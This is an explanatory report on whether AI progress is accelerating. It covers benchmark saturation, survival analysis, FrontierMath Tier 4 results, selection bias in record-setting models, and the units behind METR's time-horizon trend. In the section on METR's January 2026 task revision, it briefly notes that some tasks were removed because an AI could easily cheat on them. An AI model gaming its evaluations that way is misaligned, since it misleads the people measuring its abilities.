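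METR found even less data in other fixed lists. An AI-assisted counterexample settled the Jacobian conjecture, one of 18 problems that Stephen Smale chose in 1998. As of August, METR counted only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems as solved, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002–2003 without AI. Fixed lists can also make progress look too slow, because people tend to solve the easier problems first. On a list of 78 problems in computational geometry, 13 of the 17 solutions date from 2010 or earlier.

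METR found no clear acceleration in optimisation, where people compete to make a program faster or more accurate on a fixed test. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of a recent change. In a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, AI has made five of the record-setting improvements, but these account for a fairly small share of the total gain. After a slow period, progress in that contest has been steadier since September 2025, and METR can't tell whether unreported use of AI contributed.

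Publicity affects these records less than it affects counts of discoveries, because announcements don't change a record unless the program improves. But several of the records could easily fail to show a recent change. The company behind Gurobi, a program for solving planning and scheduling problems, reports the program's speed only once a year, and nobody has beaten the record in a long-running text-compression contest since October 2023.

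Secrecy could hide an acceleration as well. Companies have strong reasons to publicise a solved mathematical problem but keep a faster AI training method secret. Anthropic has also limited how much its Fable 5 model will help outsiders with frontier AI development. Public optimisation records could therefore stay on their old trend while progress inside the companies speeds up.

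## How the choice of benchmarks and models affects the trend

Many people infer acceleration from how quickly AI models now solve new benchmarks. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* warns that benchmarks are ever less likely to last more than a year before they saturate, meaning that the best models' scores are too close together near the top to tell the models apart. In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, the host says most benchmarks last a few months and the best ones a year or two. These impressions come mainly from benchmarks that models have already solved, and this selection alone can make benchmark lifetimes seem to shrink.

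### Right truncation and survival analysis

In a hypothetical example, every benchmark takes between one and eight years to saturate, with each whole number of years equally likely, and this distribution never changes. An analyst takes three groups of eight benchmarks and averages the saturation times of those that have saturated.

| Group launched | Solved so far | Lifetimes of the solved ones | Average |
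|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years ago | 8 of 8 | 1 to 8 years | 4.5 years |
| 4 years ago | 4 of 8 | 1 to 4 years | 2.5 years |
| 2 years ago | 2 of 8 | 1 and 2 years | 1.5 years |

Benchmark lifetimes appear to have fallen by two-thirds, although they haven't actually changed. A benchmark launched two years ago can't yet have a lifetime of five years, so the average for the newest group leaves out its long-lived benchmarks. This effect, called right truncation, makes the most recent benchmarks look shorter-lived than they are.

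Survival analysis avoids the problem by keeping the unsolved benchmarks in the calculation. The analyst records each one as having lasted at least as long as its present age, and then works out, for each year of life, what share of the benchmarks still unsolved at the start of that year were solved by its end. Multiplying the shares that survived each year gives the Kaplan–Meier estimate of how many benchmarks last how long. With all 24 benchmarks pooled, the first five years look like this:

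| Year of life | Unsolved at the start | Solved | Estimated share still unsolved at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 3 | 87.5% |
| 2 | 21 | 3 | 75% |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | 62.5% |
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 37.5% |

The number at risk falls from 21 to 12 between the second and third years because three benchmarks are solved and the six unsolved ones in the newest group are only two years old. Those six count toward the estimate for their first two years and then drop out. Continuing the estimate to year eight gives the correct average lifetime of 4.5 years, whereas the 14 solved benchmarks alone average 3.5 years.

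An analyst could test whether benchmark lifetimes are shrinking by estimating the share solved by a given age separately for each launch period. In the example, 25% of every group is solved by age two. If the share were instead 25% for benchmarks launched in 2018 and 60% for those launched in 2024, that would be evidence that benchmarks are now solved faster.

The method assumes that benchmarks drop out of the calculation for reasons unrelated to how close they are to being solved. This assumption can fail because researchers may stop running new models on a benchmark when it is nearly saturated, or when every model does so badly that the results are uninteresting.

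### What studies of benchmark lifetimes have found

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks, but they took a snapshot of which ones were saturated and did not measure how long each had taken. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance could produce:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. The index is 1 when the scores are equal and falls towards 0 as they separate. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which counts as high or very high saturation.

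The number of benchmarks that count as saturated depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculated it as if each test had only the square root of its actual number of questions. If the best model scores 90% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 85%, this method treats the test as having 20 questions and gives it an index of 0.79, which counts as saturated. Using all 400 questions lowers the index to about 0.01. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the full number of questions, the ranking of benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five bands.

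The results by age are more relevant to the claim about speed. Among benchmarks less than 24 months old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. The difference is not statistically significant. It is also surprisingly small, because if benchmarks had a constant chance of saturating each year, 42.9% within two years would imply at least 75% within five.

This pattern would appear if newer benchmarks saturated faster than older ones did, or if the sample mixed easy benchmarks that models solve immediately with hard ones that last for many years. The sample may also be missing some short-lived older benchmarks, because benchmarks drawn from companies' reports had to appear in at least five reports published since 2022, and every benchmark needed a reasonably current leaderboard. A 2019 test that models solved in a year and companies then dropped would have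 had little chance of being included.

It can also be unclear when a benchmark has saturated. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) describes benchmarks on which progress stopped and later resumed in a burst. The top models can score nearly the same because they are all stuck, which Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge is often hard to distinguish from true saturation.

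The time a benchmark takes to saturate varies a lot. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, says on the institute's podcast that GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, came out at the end of 2023 and was saturated in the winter of 2025. It therefore outlasted the arrival of reasoning models, which saturated some mathematics benchmarks immediately. MirrorCode, which requires an AI to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, is at the other extreme, because models had solved many of its early tasks before the benchmark came out.

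### FrontierMath Tier 4

A recent example is Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its 50 problems, typically by spending some weeks on a small research project and turning the result into a question whose answer a computer can check. According to an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), the best score rose from about 5% at the launch in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, reports a score of 6.3% for the early leader, OpenAI's o4-mini.

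The test changed during those 14 months. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the institute raised the token limit tenfold in November 2025 because models kept running out, and reran only some recent strong models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) explains that the institute corrected 12 of the problems and removed seven in June 2026. Scores exclude the two public problems, so they are based on 48 problems before the revision and 41 after it.

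| Model | Version | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Original | 6.3% | 3 of 48 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% | 6 of 48 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% | 18 of 48 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Revised | 58.5% | 24 of 41 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Revised | 88% | 36 of 41 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Revised | 97.6% | 40 of 41 |

GPT-5.4 Pro appears twice, with a lower score from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and a higher one from Doroshenko, who tracks benchmark results in a newsletter. The two scores differ by 21 points, out of the 91 points between o4-mini and Astra. Removing seven problems that GPT-5.4 Pro had failed would have raised its score only to 18 of 41, or 44%. The rest of the increase must come from the corrected problems or from differences between runs.

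Most of the rise is still real. On the revised version alone, the best result rose from 24 problems with GPT-5.4 Pro to 40 with Astra. The quality of the solutions seems to have improved as well. At launch, models had solved only three problems, and those solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models had not properly justified. When Astra solved the last remaining problem, the problem's author, Jay Pantone, told 量子位 that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's approach was close to his own.

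But 14 months is the lifetime of only one benchmark, and people discuss it because that lifetime has ended. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) introduced 68 unsolved problems, on which Astra scored 3% and four other models scored 0%. A list of solved benchmarks compiled that month would have included Tier 4 but not *FrontierMath Erdős*.

### Benchmarks set just beyond current models

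Benchmark launch dates can create a trend toward shorter lifetimes, as FrontierMath shows. Tiers 1–3, which range from hard undergraduate problems to early research, came out in November 2024, when the leading models solved less than 2%. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on them in June 2026, and 88% on Tier 4. A table of benchmark lifetimes would list 19 months for Tiers 1–3 and 11 months for Tier 4. But the same model reached both scores in the same month, and Tier 4 has the shorter lifetime because it launched eight months later.

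This can happen whenever one strong model saturates several benchmarks at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 98% on Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench for a single release. The newest of the benchmarks saturated together will always have the shortest time between publication and saturation.

Designers also choose how hard a benchmark is for models when it is released. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) says that new tests must find places where models still struggle, so their difficulty depends on what models can do at the time. If designers always set tests the same distance ahead of current ability, and ability rose at a constant rate, benchmark lifetimes would stay the same even as the tests became harder. A benchmark's lifetime is that distance divided by the rate of improvement, and both can change. A short lifetime could therefore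 reflect a small distance or fast improvement.

Item response theory makes this easier to see. If a model's chance of solving a problem is σ(a(θ − b)), then going from 5% to 95% requires its ability θ to rise by 5.9/a. With ability rising by v units a year, the benchmark lasts 5.9/(av) years. Two things besides faster progress will shorten that:

- **A higher starting score.** Going from 40% to 95% takes only 57% as long as going from 5% to 95%. Burnham says that it was once very easy to make a benchmark on which models scored zero and that it now takes more ingenuity. One test that Epoch AI staff improvised, on matching furniture parts to the assembly instructions, started with the top models at about 40%.
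- **Problems of similar difficulty.** Across a whole benchmark, a is larger when the problems are alike, because models then fail nearly all of them until they can suddenly solve nearly all. Doubling a halves the lifetime.

The time spent building a benchmark also shortens its published lifetime. A benchmark that takes six months to build has lost six months of its useful life before anyone else sees it, which is roughly what happened to the easier MirrorCode tasks. The faster models improve, the larger the share of useful life lost this way, so very short published lifetimes reflect both fast model progress and slow benchmark construction.

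### Training towards the test

Companies can shorten a benchmark's life by training on its questions or similar ones. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) attributes saturation both to more capable models and to test data that was probably included in training. Keeping the questions private is the usual defence, but Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. Only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, so they could easily have missed a large benefit.

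FrontierMath allows a more direct check for leaked answers. OpenAI paid for its development and has access to 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20. If OpenAI's models had learned the answers, they should do better on the 28. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the withheld ones. A leak would have produced the opposite difference, and Epoch AI did not find this one significant.

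Practice on the same kind of problem is harder to rule out, and it may matter more for trends. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, notes that many of METR's tasks were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning exercises, which test skills that companies were already working hard to improve. Only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 fell, so one or two extra successes there could noticeably lengthen a model's time horizon. The post argues that a measure made up of skills that companies prioritize will rise faster than general ability, though it does not accuse any company of targeting METR's chart.

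Astra's other results fit that complaint fairly well. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 83% on Tier 4, so the number of failures fell from seven to one. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Astra 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Sol 162, and reports that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Astra and Sol tie at 61 on another broad index, reported in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The measured improvement from Sol to Astra therefore ranges from a large gain on Tier 4 to none on the Artificial Analysis index.

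A company that trains a model for mathematics and gets one that solves research problems has made real progress in mathematics. But it is a mistake to assume that AI as a whole is improving at the same rate.

### Fitting record-setting models only

The choice of models can mislead in the same way as the choice of benchmarks. METR and Epoch AI have usually fitted their trends only to record-setting models. This makes sense for measuring what the best available AI can do, but record scores are partly due to luck, and luck contributes more as the number of attempts grows.

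Let several models have exactly the same ability, and let each measured score include a random error with standard deviation σ. For normally distributed errors, the best score among them is expected to exceed their true level by the following amounts:

| Number of equally good models | Expected excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 5 | 1.16σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |

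If model scores are independent draws from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ, and companies release two models one year and ten the next, the record score rises by about 1σ on average without any improvement in the models. More frequent releases can therefore look like faster progress.

For time horizons, the effect is noticeable but limited. METR's intervals often span a factor of two in each direction, which makes σ about half a doubling. If the true doubling time is seven months, horizons grow by 1.7 doublings in a year. Half a doubling of luck raises that to 2.2, which makes the doubling time appear to be 5.4 months. To get the same boost again the next year, companies would have to release about 100 equally good models. The effect therefore fades quickly and can't by itself explain a doubling time that has stayed near half its old value for two years or more. Even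 half a doubling is probably an overestimate, since all the models attempt the same tasks and so share part of the error in their horizons.

A model's score on a single run depends partly on luck. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro that each solved six problems. Four problems were solved in both runs, and another four in only one. If those last four were coin flips for this model, the standard deviation of its score would be one problem, or about two percentage points. That is tiny compared with the rise from 6% to 98%, but it is enough to decide which of two similar models holds the record.

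Models also differ in true ability, so releasing more of them makes it more likely that one will be exceptionally good. A record set this way reflects a better model that people can use, but it doesn't show that the typical model is improving faster. An analyst should therefore say whether the trend describes the best model or the typical one.

Leaving out models that set no record can also hide periods of slow progress. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR adds models mainly when it expects them to push the frontier. A run of disappointing releases then appears as a gap between two points on a rising line, whereas a chart of every release would show a flat stretch.

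Two of Epoch AI's data preparation methods help with these problems. One is to fit the main numbered releases, whether or not they set a record, which stops the analyst from choosing models based on their scores. But companies still decide which models get a new number, and may reserve it for one that did well. The other is to interpolate daily between records, which corrects for more frequent releases but not for a lucky score, because the line still runs through it. Epoch AI found acceleration with both methods, which is reassuring because their weaknesses differ.

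### OpenAI's "AI and Compute"

An older trend shows how much the choice of systems can matter even when measurement error is small. In *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated the computing power used to train a selection of well-known AI systems. The computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It rose about 300,000-fold in roughly five years, from AlexNet, which classified images, to AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself.

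*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) repeated the exercise with 123 notable systems and found a doubling time of about six months since 2010. At that pace, computing power would have grown about 1,000-fold in five years. AlphaGo Zero therefore used almost 300 times as much computing power as the broader trend would predict starting from AlexNet.

Much of that excess comes from comparing two different kinds of system. Sevilla and colleagues found that a separate class of large-scale models appeared around the end of 2015, using 10 to 100 times as much computing power as ordinary ones. The 3.4-month line starts with an ordinary system and ends with a large-scale one, so it treats a one-off jump as steady growth. Removing a jump of that size would lengthen the doubling time to between 4.0 and 5.2 months. By this rough calculation, the jump accounts for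 40% to 80% of the excess, measured in doublings. The rest could come from AlphaGo Zero's unusual size, even among large models, and from the different years the two studies cover.

Amodei and Hernandez were right that the largest training runs grew that fast for a time, but the pace couldn't be extrapolated. Another five years of it would have multiplied computing power by a further 200,000, whereas the computing power used to train the large-scale models in the 2022 study doubled only about every ten months, which is a 64-fold increase in five years. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used to train notable models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, doubling every five to six months.

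## How the vertical axis affects the trend

The shape of a trend also depends on the units on the vertical axis. Results for the same series of models can level off in percentage points, rise in a nearly straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and curve sharply upward in hours. All three charts can be accurate, because each unit stretches some parts of the range of ability and squeezes others.

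### Percentage scores

On an imaginary benchmark, a model's chance of answering correctly is σ(θ − b), a formula from item response theory in which θ is the model's ability and b is the difficulty of the questions. The best model's ability rises by exactly one unit every year.

| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 5% | |
| 1 | −2 | 12% | 7 points |
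| 2 | −1 | 27% | 15 points |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 23 points |
| 4 | 1 | 73% | 23 points |
| 5 | 2 | 88% | 15 points |
| 6 | 3 | 95% | 7 points |
| 7 | 4 | 98% | 3 points |

Ability rose at the same rate throughout, but an analyst who sees only the first three years of scores will report that yearly gains have tripled, and one who sees only the last three will report that progress is stalling. A score can't exceed 100%, so it must flatten however fast the models improve, and the plateau isn't evidence of a limit on ability.

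Converting each score p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), removes the distortion, but only if the logistic formula is right. The second column of the table shows the converted scores, which form a straight line. The conversion also makes the top of the scale very sensitive to single questions. On a 50-question test, 48 correct answers give log-odds of 3.2, 49 give 3.9 and 50 give infinity.

Converting scores into time horizons stretches the top of the scale in a similar way. The next table assumes tasks spread evenly on a logarithmic axis from one second to 30 hours, roughly the range of METR's tasks. It also assumes that the AI's success rate falls with task length so that its 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon.

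| Share of tasks completed | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 minutes |
| 55% | 10 minutes |
| 70% | 59 minutes |
| 75% | 1.8 hours |
| 90% | 16 hours |
| 95% | 50 hours |
| 99% | 410 hours |

Going from 70% to 75% nearly doubles the horizon, going from 90% to 95% triples it, and going from 95% to 99% multiplies it by eight. The horizons at 95% and 99% are longer than any task in the set, so they depend entirely on the assumed shape of the success curve.

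Real task sets also have gaps, which make individual results matter more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed none of METR's tasks between two and four hours long. *How to game the METR plot* points out that there were only six, mostly cybersecurity contests, and suggests that Anthropic may have been cautious about training its models in that field.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had a similar argument in 2023 about model size instead of release dates. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues had described "emergent abilities", which small language models lacked and larger ones seemed to acquire suddenly. On some arithmetic tests, scores stayed near zero as models grew and then rose sharply.

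Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. Many tests gave credit only for fully correct answers. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, its chance of getting a five-digit answer right is p⁵. As p rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, that chance goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic answers, the models improved smoothly with size. They also made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly, just by choosing a strict enough score.

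However, an accountant gets little benefit from a sum with four correct digits out of five, so the strict score can be the better guide to when a model becomes useful, even though it is a bad guide to how quickly the underlying skill is improving.

### Whether capability has natural units

Gregory Lewis, a critic whom Nguyen and Fithian cite, goes further, arguing that no measure of general AI capability has natural units. To say that capability is accelerating, an analyst needs a scale on which each additional unit means the same amount of improvement. A mathematics test doesn't provide one, as a temperature scale does, because someone who scores six out of ten is probably better at mathematics than someone who scores four, but not 50% better.

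Lewis argues that a score measures capability only if it reflects the skill the test is meant to measure, and that skill reflects the broader capability people care about. Even if these connections are loose, the scores usually rank two models in the right order. But the gap between their scores reflects the gap in their capability only if both connections are almost exact.

On the ECI, the distances between models depend on the logistic curve that Epoch AI assumes for every benchmark. Another curve would space the same models differently, although Lewis thinks the overall picture would change little. The larger worry is that people design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. The ECI and time horizon both steepened in 2024, but Lewis suggests that a shared measurement artefact could explain both changes, so the two measures may not confirm each other.

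Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 had one of about 12. If capability were proportional to hours, Opus 4.6 would have added more capability than all earlier AI research combined. On a logarithmic axis, the increase was a little over one doubling, out of 14 since GPT-2.

Lewis's argument is very strong against statements such as "this model is twice as capable", but weaker against statements about dates. METR estimates that AI models first completed half of one-hour tasks in early 2025 and half of 12-hour tasks about a year later. Changing the axis would not change those dates. The argument is stronger against extrapolation, because a forecast that the next twelvefold increase will also take a year assumes that the two increases are equally hard.

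One reply is that human working time at least has a practical meaning. A manager knows what a four-hour programming job is, but three points on the ECI mean nothing outside the index. Nguyen and Fithian consider this link to an outside unit the key idea of METR's chart, and they cite the Lexile Framework, a scale for reading ability, as a precedent. Combining many benchmarks in the ECI means giving up this link.

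Tasks that take humans an hour are harder for AI in some fields than in others. METR found only a weak connection between human time and AI success on tasks that involve understanding video, and Matthias Mertens and colleagues found the same across a broad range of paid work. Even within AI research, Naam calculates that the best model of 1 September 2026 had a horizon of 26.7 hours when inferred from its ECI score, 133 times as long as OpenAI's estimate from its internal work, which is therefore about 12 minutes.

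Even when the unit is human time, the growth rate also depends on how the horizon is defined. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's data to estimate the human-relative horizon, the longest task that an AI completes at least as reliably as people do. That horizon doubles every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubles every 6.8 months over the same period.

Both can be true because the human-relative horizon rises as a power of the AI's 50% horizon. The exponent is β/(β − γ), where β and γ are the rates at which AI and human success fall with task length. If γ stays at about 72% of β, the exponent is 3.6. Each doubling of the 50% horizon then multiplies the human-relative horizon by about 12, which shortens the doubling time from 6.8 months to 1.9. Under that condition, both horizons grow exponentially, in hours, for the same models, so the doubling time depends on the chosen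 measure as well as on AI progress.

### Human time and difficulty for AI

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

In this formula, p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, α is the AI's ability, and β is a slope that all the AI systems share. The function f, a spline (a smooth curve made of joined pieces), converts human time into difficulty for AI and cannot fall as tasks get longer. If f is a straight line, the formula is METR's with a shared slope.

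The best-fitting curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take people 3 minutes are about as hard for AI as tasks that take 25. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

In an invented example, each doubling of task length adds one unit of difficulty outside the flat region and a fifth of a unit inside it, and AI ability rises by one unit every seven months. The horizon then goes from 3 to 30 minutes in less than five months but takes 23 months to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A chart of horizons would show a burst followed by a slowdown, even though ability improved at a constant pace.

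The flat region seems to be real. METR's tasks belong to 79 families of similar tasks. Nguyen and Fithian left out about a fifth of the families at a time and predicted the results on them. The flexible curve beat the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. So did a more elaborate version that gives each task its own difficulty and allows for similar results when an AI repeats a task. That allowance matters because an AI's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

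Most of the improvement came from AI systems from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the flexible and straight versions gave nearly the same success curves. The flat region therefore affects the results for 2023 and 2024 much more than those for 2026.

Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the exponential growth. Neither their method nor METR's uses release dates to estimate horizons, so the growth is a pattern in the results, not something the formula builds in.

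Unexpectedly, they also found that when they rescaled their estimates of ability, α, to match METR's axis, the two series were almost identical, with an R-squared of 0.996. Their own time horizons were visibly further from METR's. A straight line has to fit tasks of every length, so it passes through the flat region without following it. In effect, METR's chart plots ability on an axis labelled in hours.

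This makes the hours scale less trustworthy between 2 and 30 minutes, but it also means the flat region can't explain why METR's trend steepened. Ability on Nguyen and Fithian's scale should show nearly the same steepening. That scale still depends on a logistic curve, so Lewis's objection applies to it too.

Tasks longer than 30 hours are a bigger problem for forecasts. Difficulty could level off again or start to rise more steeply at some greater length, and METR's straight-line formula would not show either change.

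### METR's modelling choices

METR examined its own assumptions in March 2026, after finding an error in how it fitted the success curves. The fit used a common technique called regularisation, which penalised steep slopes and so made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong AI completes most of the tasks, so a shallower curve fits its results only if the 50% point moves to longer tasks. For a weak AI, the 50% point moves to shorter ones. The error therefore lengthened the newest horizons and shortened some of the oldest, which made the trend too steep. Correcting it cut recent horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling.

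Analysts also choose the shape of the success curve. A logistic curve gives a strong AI almost no chance of failing a very short task, yet real systems sometimes fail at trivial tasks. METR tried capping the success rate at 99.5%, using curves that allow more failures on easy tasks, and using methods that assume no particular formula. Across the reasonable alternatives, the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about two, more than its 50% horizon did. The horizons of most other models varied less because they were further from the lengths of the longest tasks.

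The growth itself seems to depend less on this choice. A reply to *How to game the METR plot* argues that many different curves still produce the exponential trend.

In an earlier note on the limits of time horizon, METR said that a spline would be better than its logistic curve, but that it kept the simpler method partly so that people could understand it. When METR later tried splines, it fitted a separate one for each AI, and they predicted held-out results no better than a logistic curve with a shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian think their spline did better because all the AI systems share it, so each system's results help determine the curve's shape.

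In its March note, METR was least sure about errors in the human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four.

Errors in estimating task length don't simply cancel out at the top of the range. If a set has many four-hour tasks and few 16-hour ones, a fair share of the tasks labelled "16 hours" will be four-hour tasks that somebody overestimated. An AI that can do four-hour tasks will then appear to succeed at 16-hour ones.

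To estimate the size of this effect, METR added more random error to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This gave a very uncertain estimate of a 30% reduction for the strongest models. A simpler check, treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, shortened recent horizons by 10–15%. Some models still had horizons above eight hours, so a few greatly overestimated task lengths can't be the main reason for the long horizons.

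METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these modelling decisions. For example, excluding the public tasks cut its estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about seven. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time, while Opus 4.6 succeeded between 86% and 100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the results are genuine.

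### The January 2026 task revision

METR had already shown how much the tasks matter when it revised them two months earlier. It added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring had errors or an AI could easily cheat on them. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then retested 14 models.

| Model | Horizon on old tasks | Horizon on new tasks | Change |
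|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Nearly all of the new estimates lie within METR's old intervals, so no single change is surprising. Together, though, the changes make the trend steeper, because the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. Between the first GPT-4 and GPT-5, the horizon grew 26-fold on the old tasks and 61-fold on the new ones, which shortens the doubling time for that pair from about 188 days to 148.

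METR had also changed the software that runs the tests. On the old tasks, this lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. METR attributes most of the overall change to the new tasks and to chance, since three models each had nearly the same horizon on the new tasks with the old software as with the new.

The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this is weaker evidence of a stable long-run trend than it appears. METR did not test GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks and kept their old horizons in the new trend, so the two long-run trends share their earliest points and were more likely to agree.

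METR had no strict rule for choosing the new tasks, and it believes they have a slightly different mix of difficulty and therefore measure a slightly different trend. The revision still made the measurements more precise. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval went from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times.

### Why levels are less stable than slopes

How a measurement error affects the trend depends on whether the error is the same at every task length. The table shows three changes to an exponentially growing series of horizons.

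| Change to the horizons | Doubling time | Line on a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all of them by 2.3 | Stays the same | Moves up without tilting |
| Square all of them | Halves | Becomes steeper but stays straight |
| Square only those above one hour, measured in hours | Halves above one hour | Bends upward at one hour |

Many errors in human times resemble the first row. A study that hired slower programmers, for instance, would record longer times for every task.

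In November 2026, ErnestScribbler tested how METR's treatment of task lengths affects its time horizons. METR's method treats each task's length as known exactly, although some lengths come from only a few successful attempts and others from guesses. It also leaves out people who tried and failed. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, which makes sense because someone who gives up after five hours has shown that the task can take longer than the successful times suggest.

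A systematic error in the human times produced the largest change in horizons, a factor of 2.3, while doubling times changed by less than 10%. That factor is 1.2 doublings, so it would shift the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by about eight months if horizons double every seven months, and by about four months if they double every 3.6 months.

A longer trend also makes the slope less sensitive to errors at either end. METR's horizons doubled about 14 times between GPT-2 and Opus 4.6, so an error of one doubling at one end changes the average doubling time by only about 7%. Over eight doublings, the same error changes it by about 12%. Doubling times for recent models, which matter most for claims of acceleration, are therefore less reliable than the long-run figure.

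ErnestScribbler's limit of 10% also applies only to errors in the human times, because the analysis did not test a different set of tasks. When METR revised its tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth.

METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, though this remains untested. If it did, the human times recorded for long tasks are too short relative to those for short tasks, and the fitted trend is too shallow.

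For example, the people who did eight-hour tasks might have worked twice as fast as those who did one-minute tasks, with speed rising gradually in between. The recorded range from one minute to eight hours is 8.9 doublings, but it would be 9.9 for a person of constant skill. A doubling time of 196 days would then become about 176 days. If the difference in skill began only with tasks longer than an hour, it would affect only the newest models, and METR's chart would understate any recent acceleration.

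METR worries that its time estimates for long tasks are too high, which would have the opposite effect and exaggerate recent growth. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test whether stronger people did the harder tasks. Until someone does that test, it is unclear which error is larger.

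## Whether and when the trend changed slope

An analyst who trusts the measurements still has to decide whether one straight line or two describe them better. The statement "progress sped up in 2024 because of reasoning models" combines three claims, which are that the slope changed, that it changed in 2024, and that reasoning models caused the change. Data can show clearly that the slope changed even when they can't date the change to within a year, and it is hard to argue for a cause without a date.

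### A line with one bend

The usual model for a change of slope is a straight line with a single bend:

y = a + bt + c · max(0, t − τ)

Here t is the release date, and y is the measure on a scale where steady progress is a straight line, such as the logarithm of time horizon or an ECI score. The last term is zero before the breakpoint τ and grows steadily afterwards. The slope is b before the break and b + c after it, and the two lines meet at τ. If y counts doublings of the time horizon, b = 1.7 per year means a doubling time of seven months, and c = 1.7 per year means that the doubling time halves after the break.

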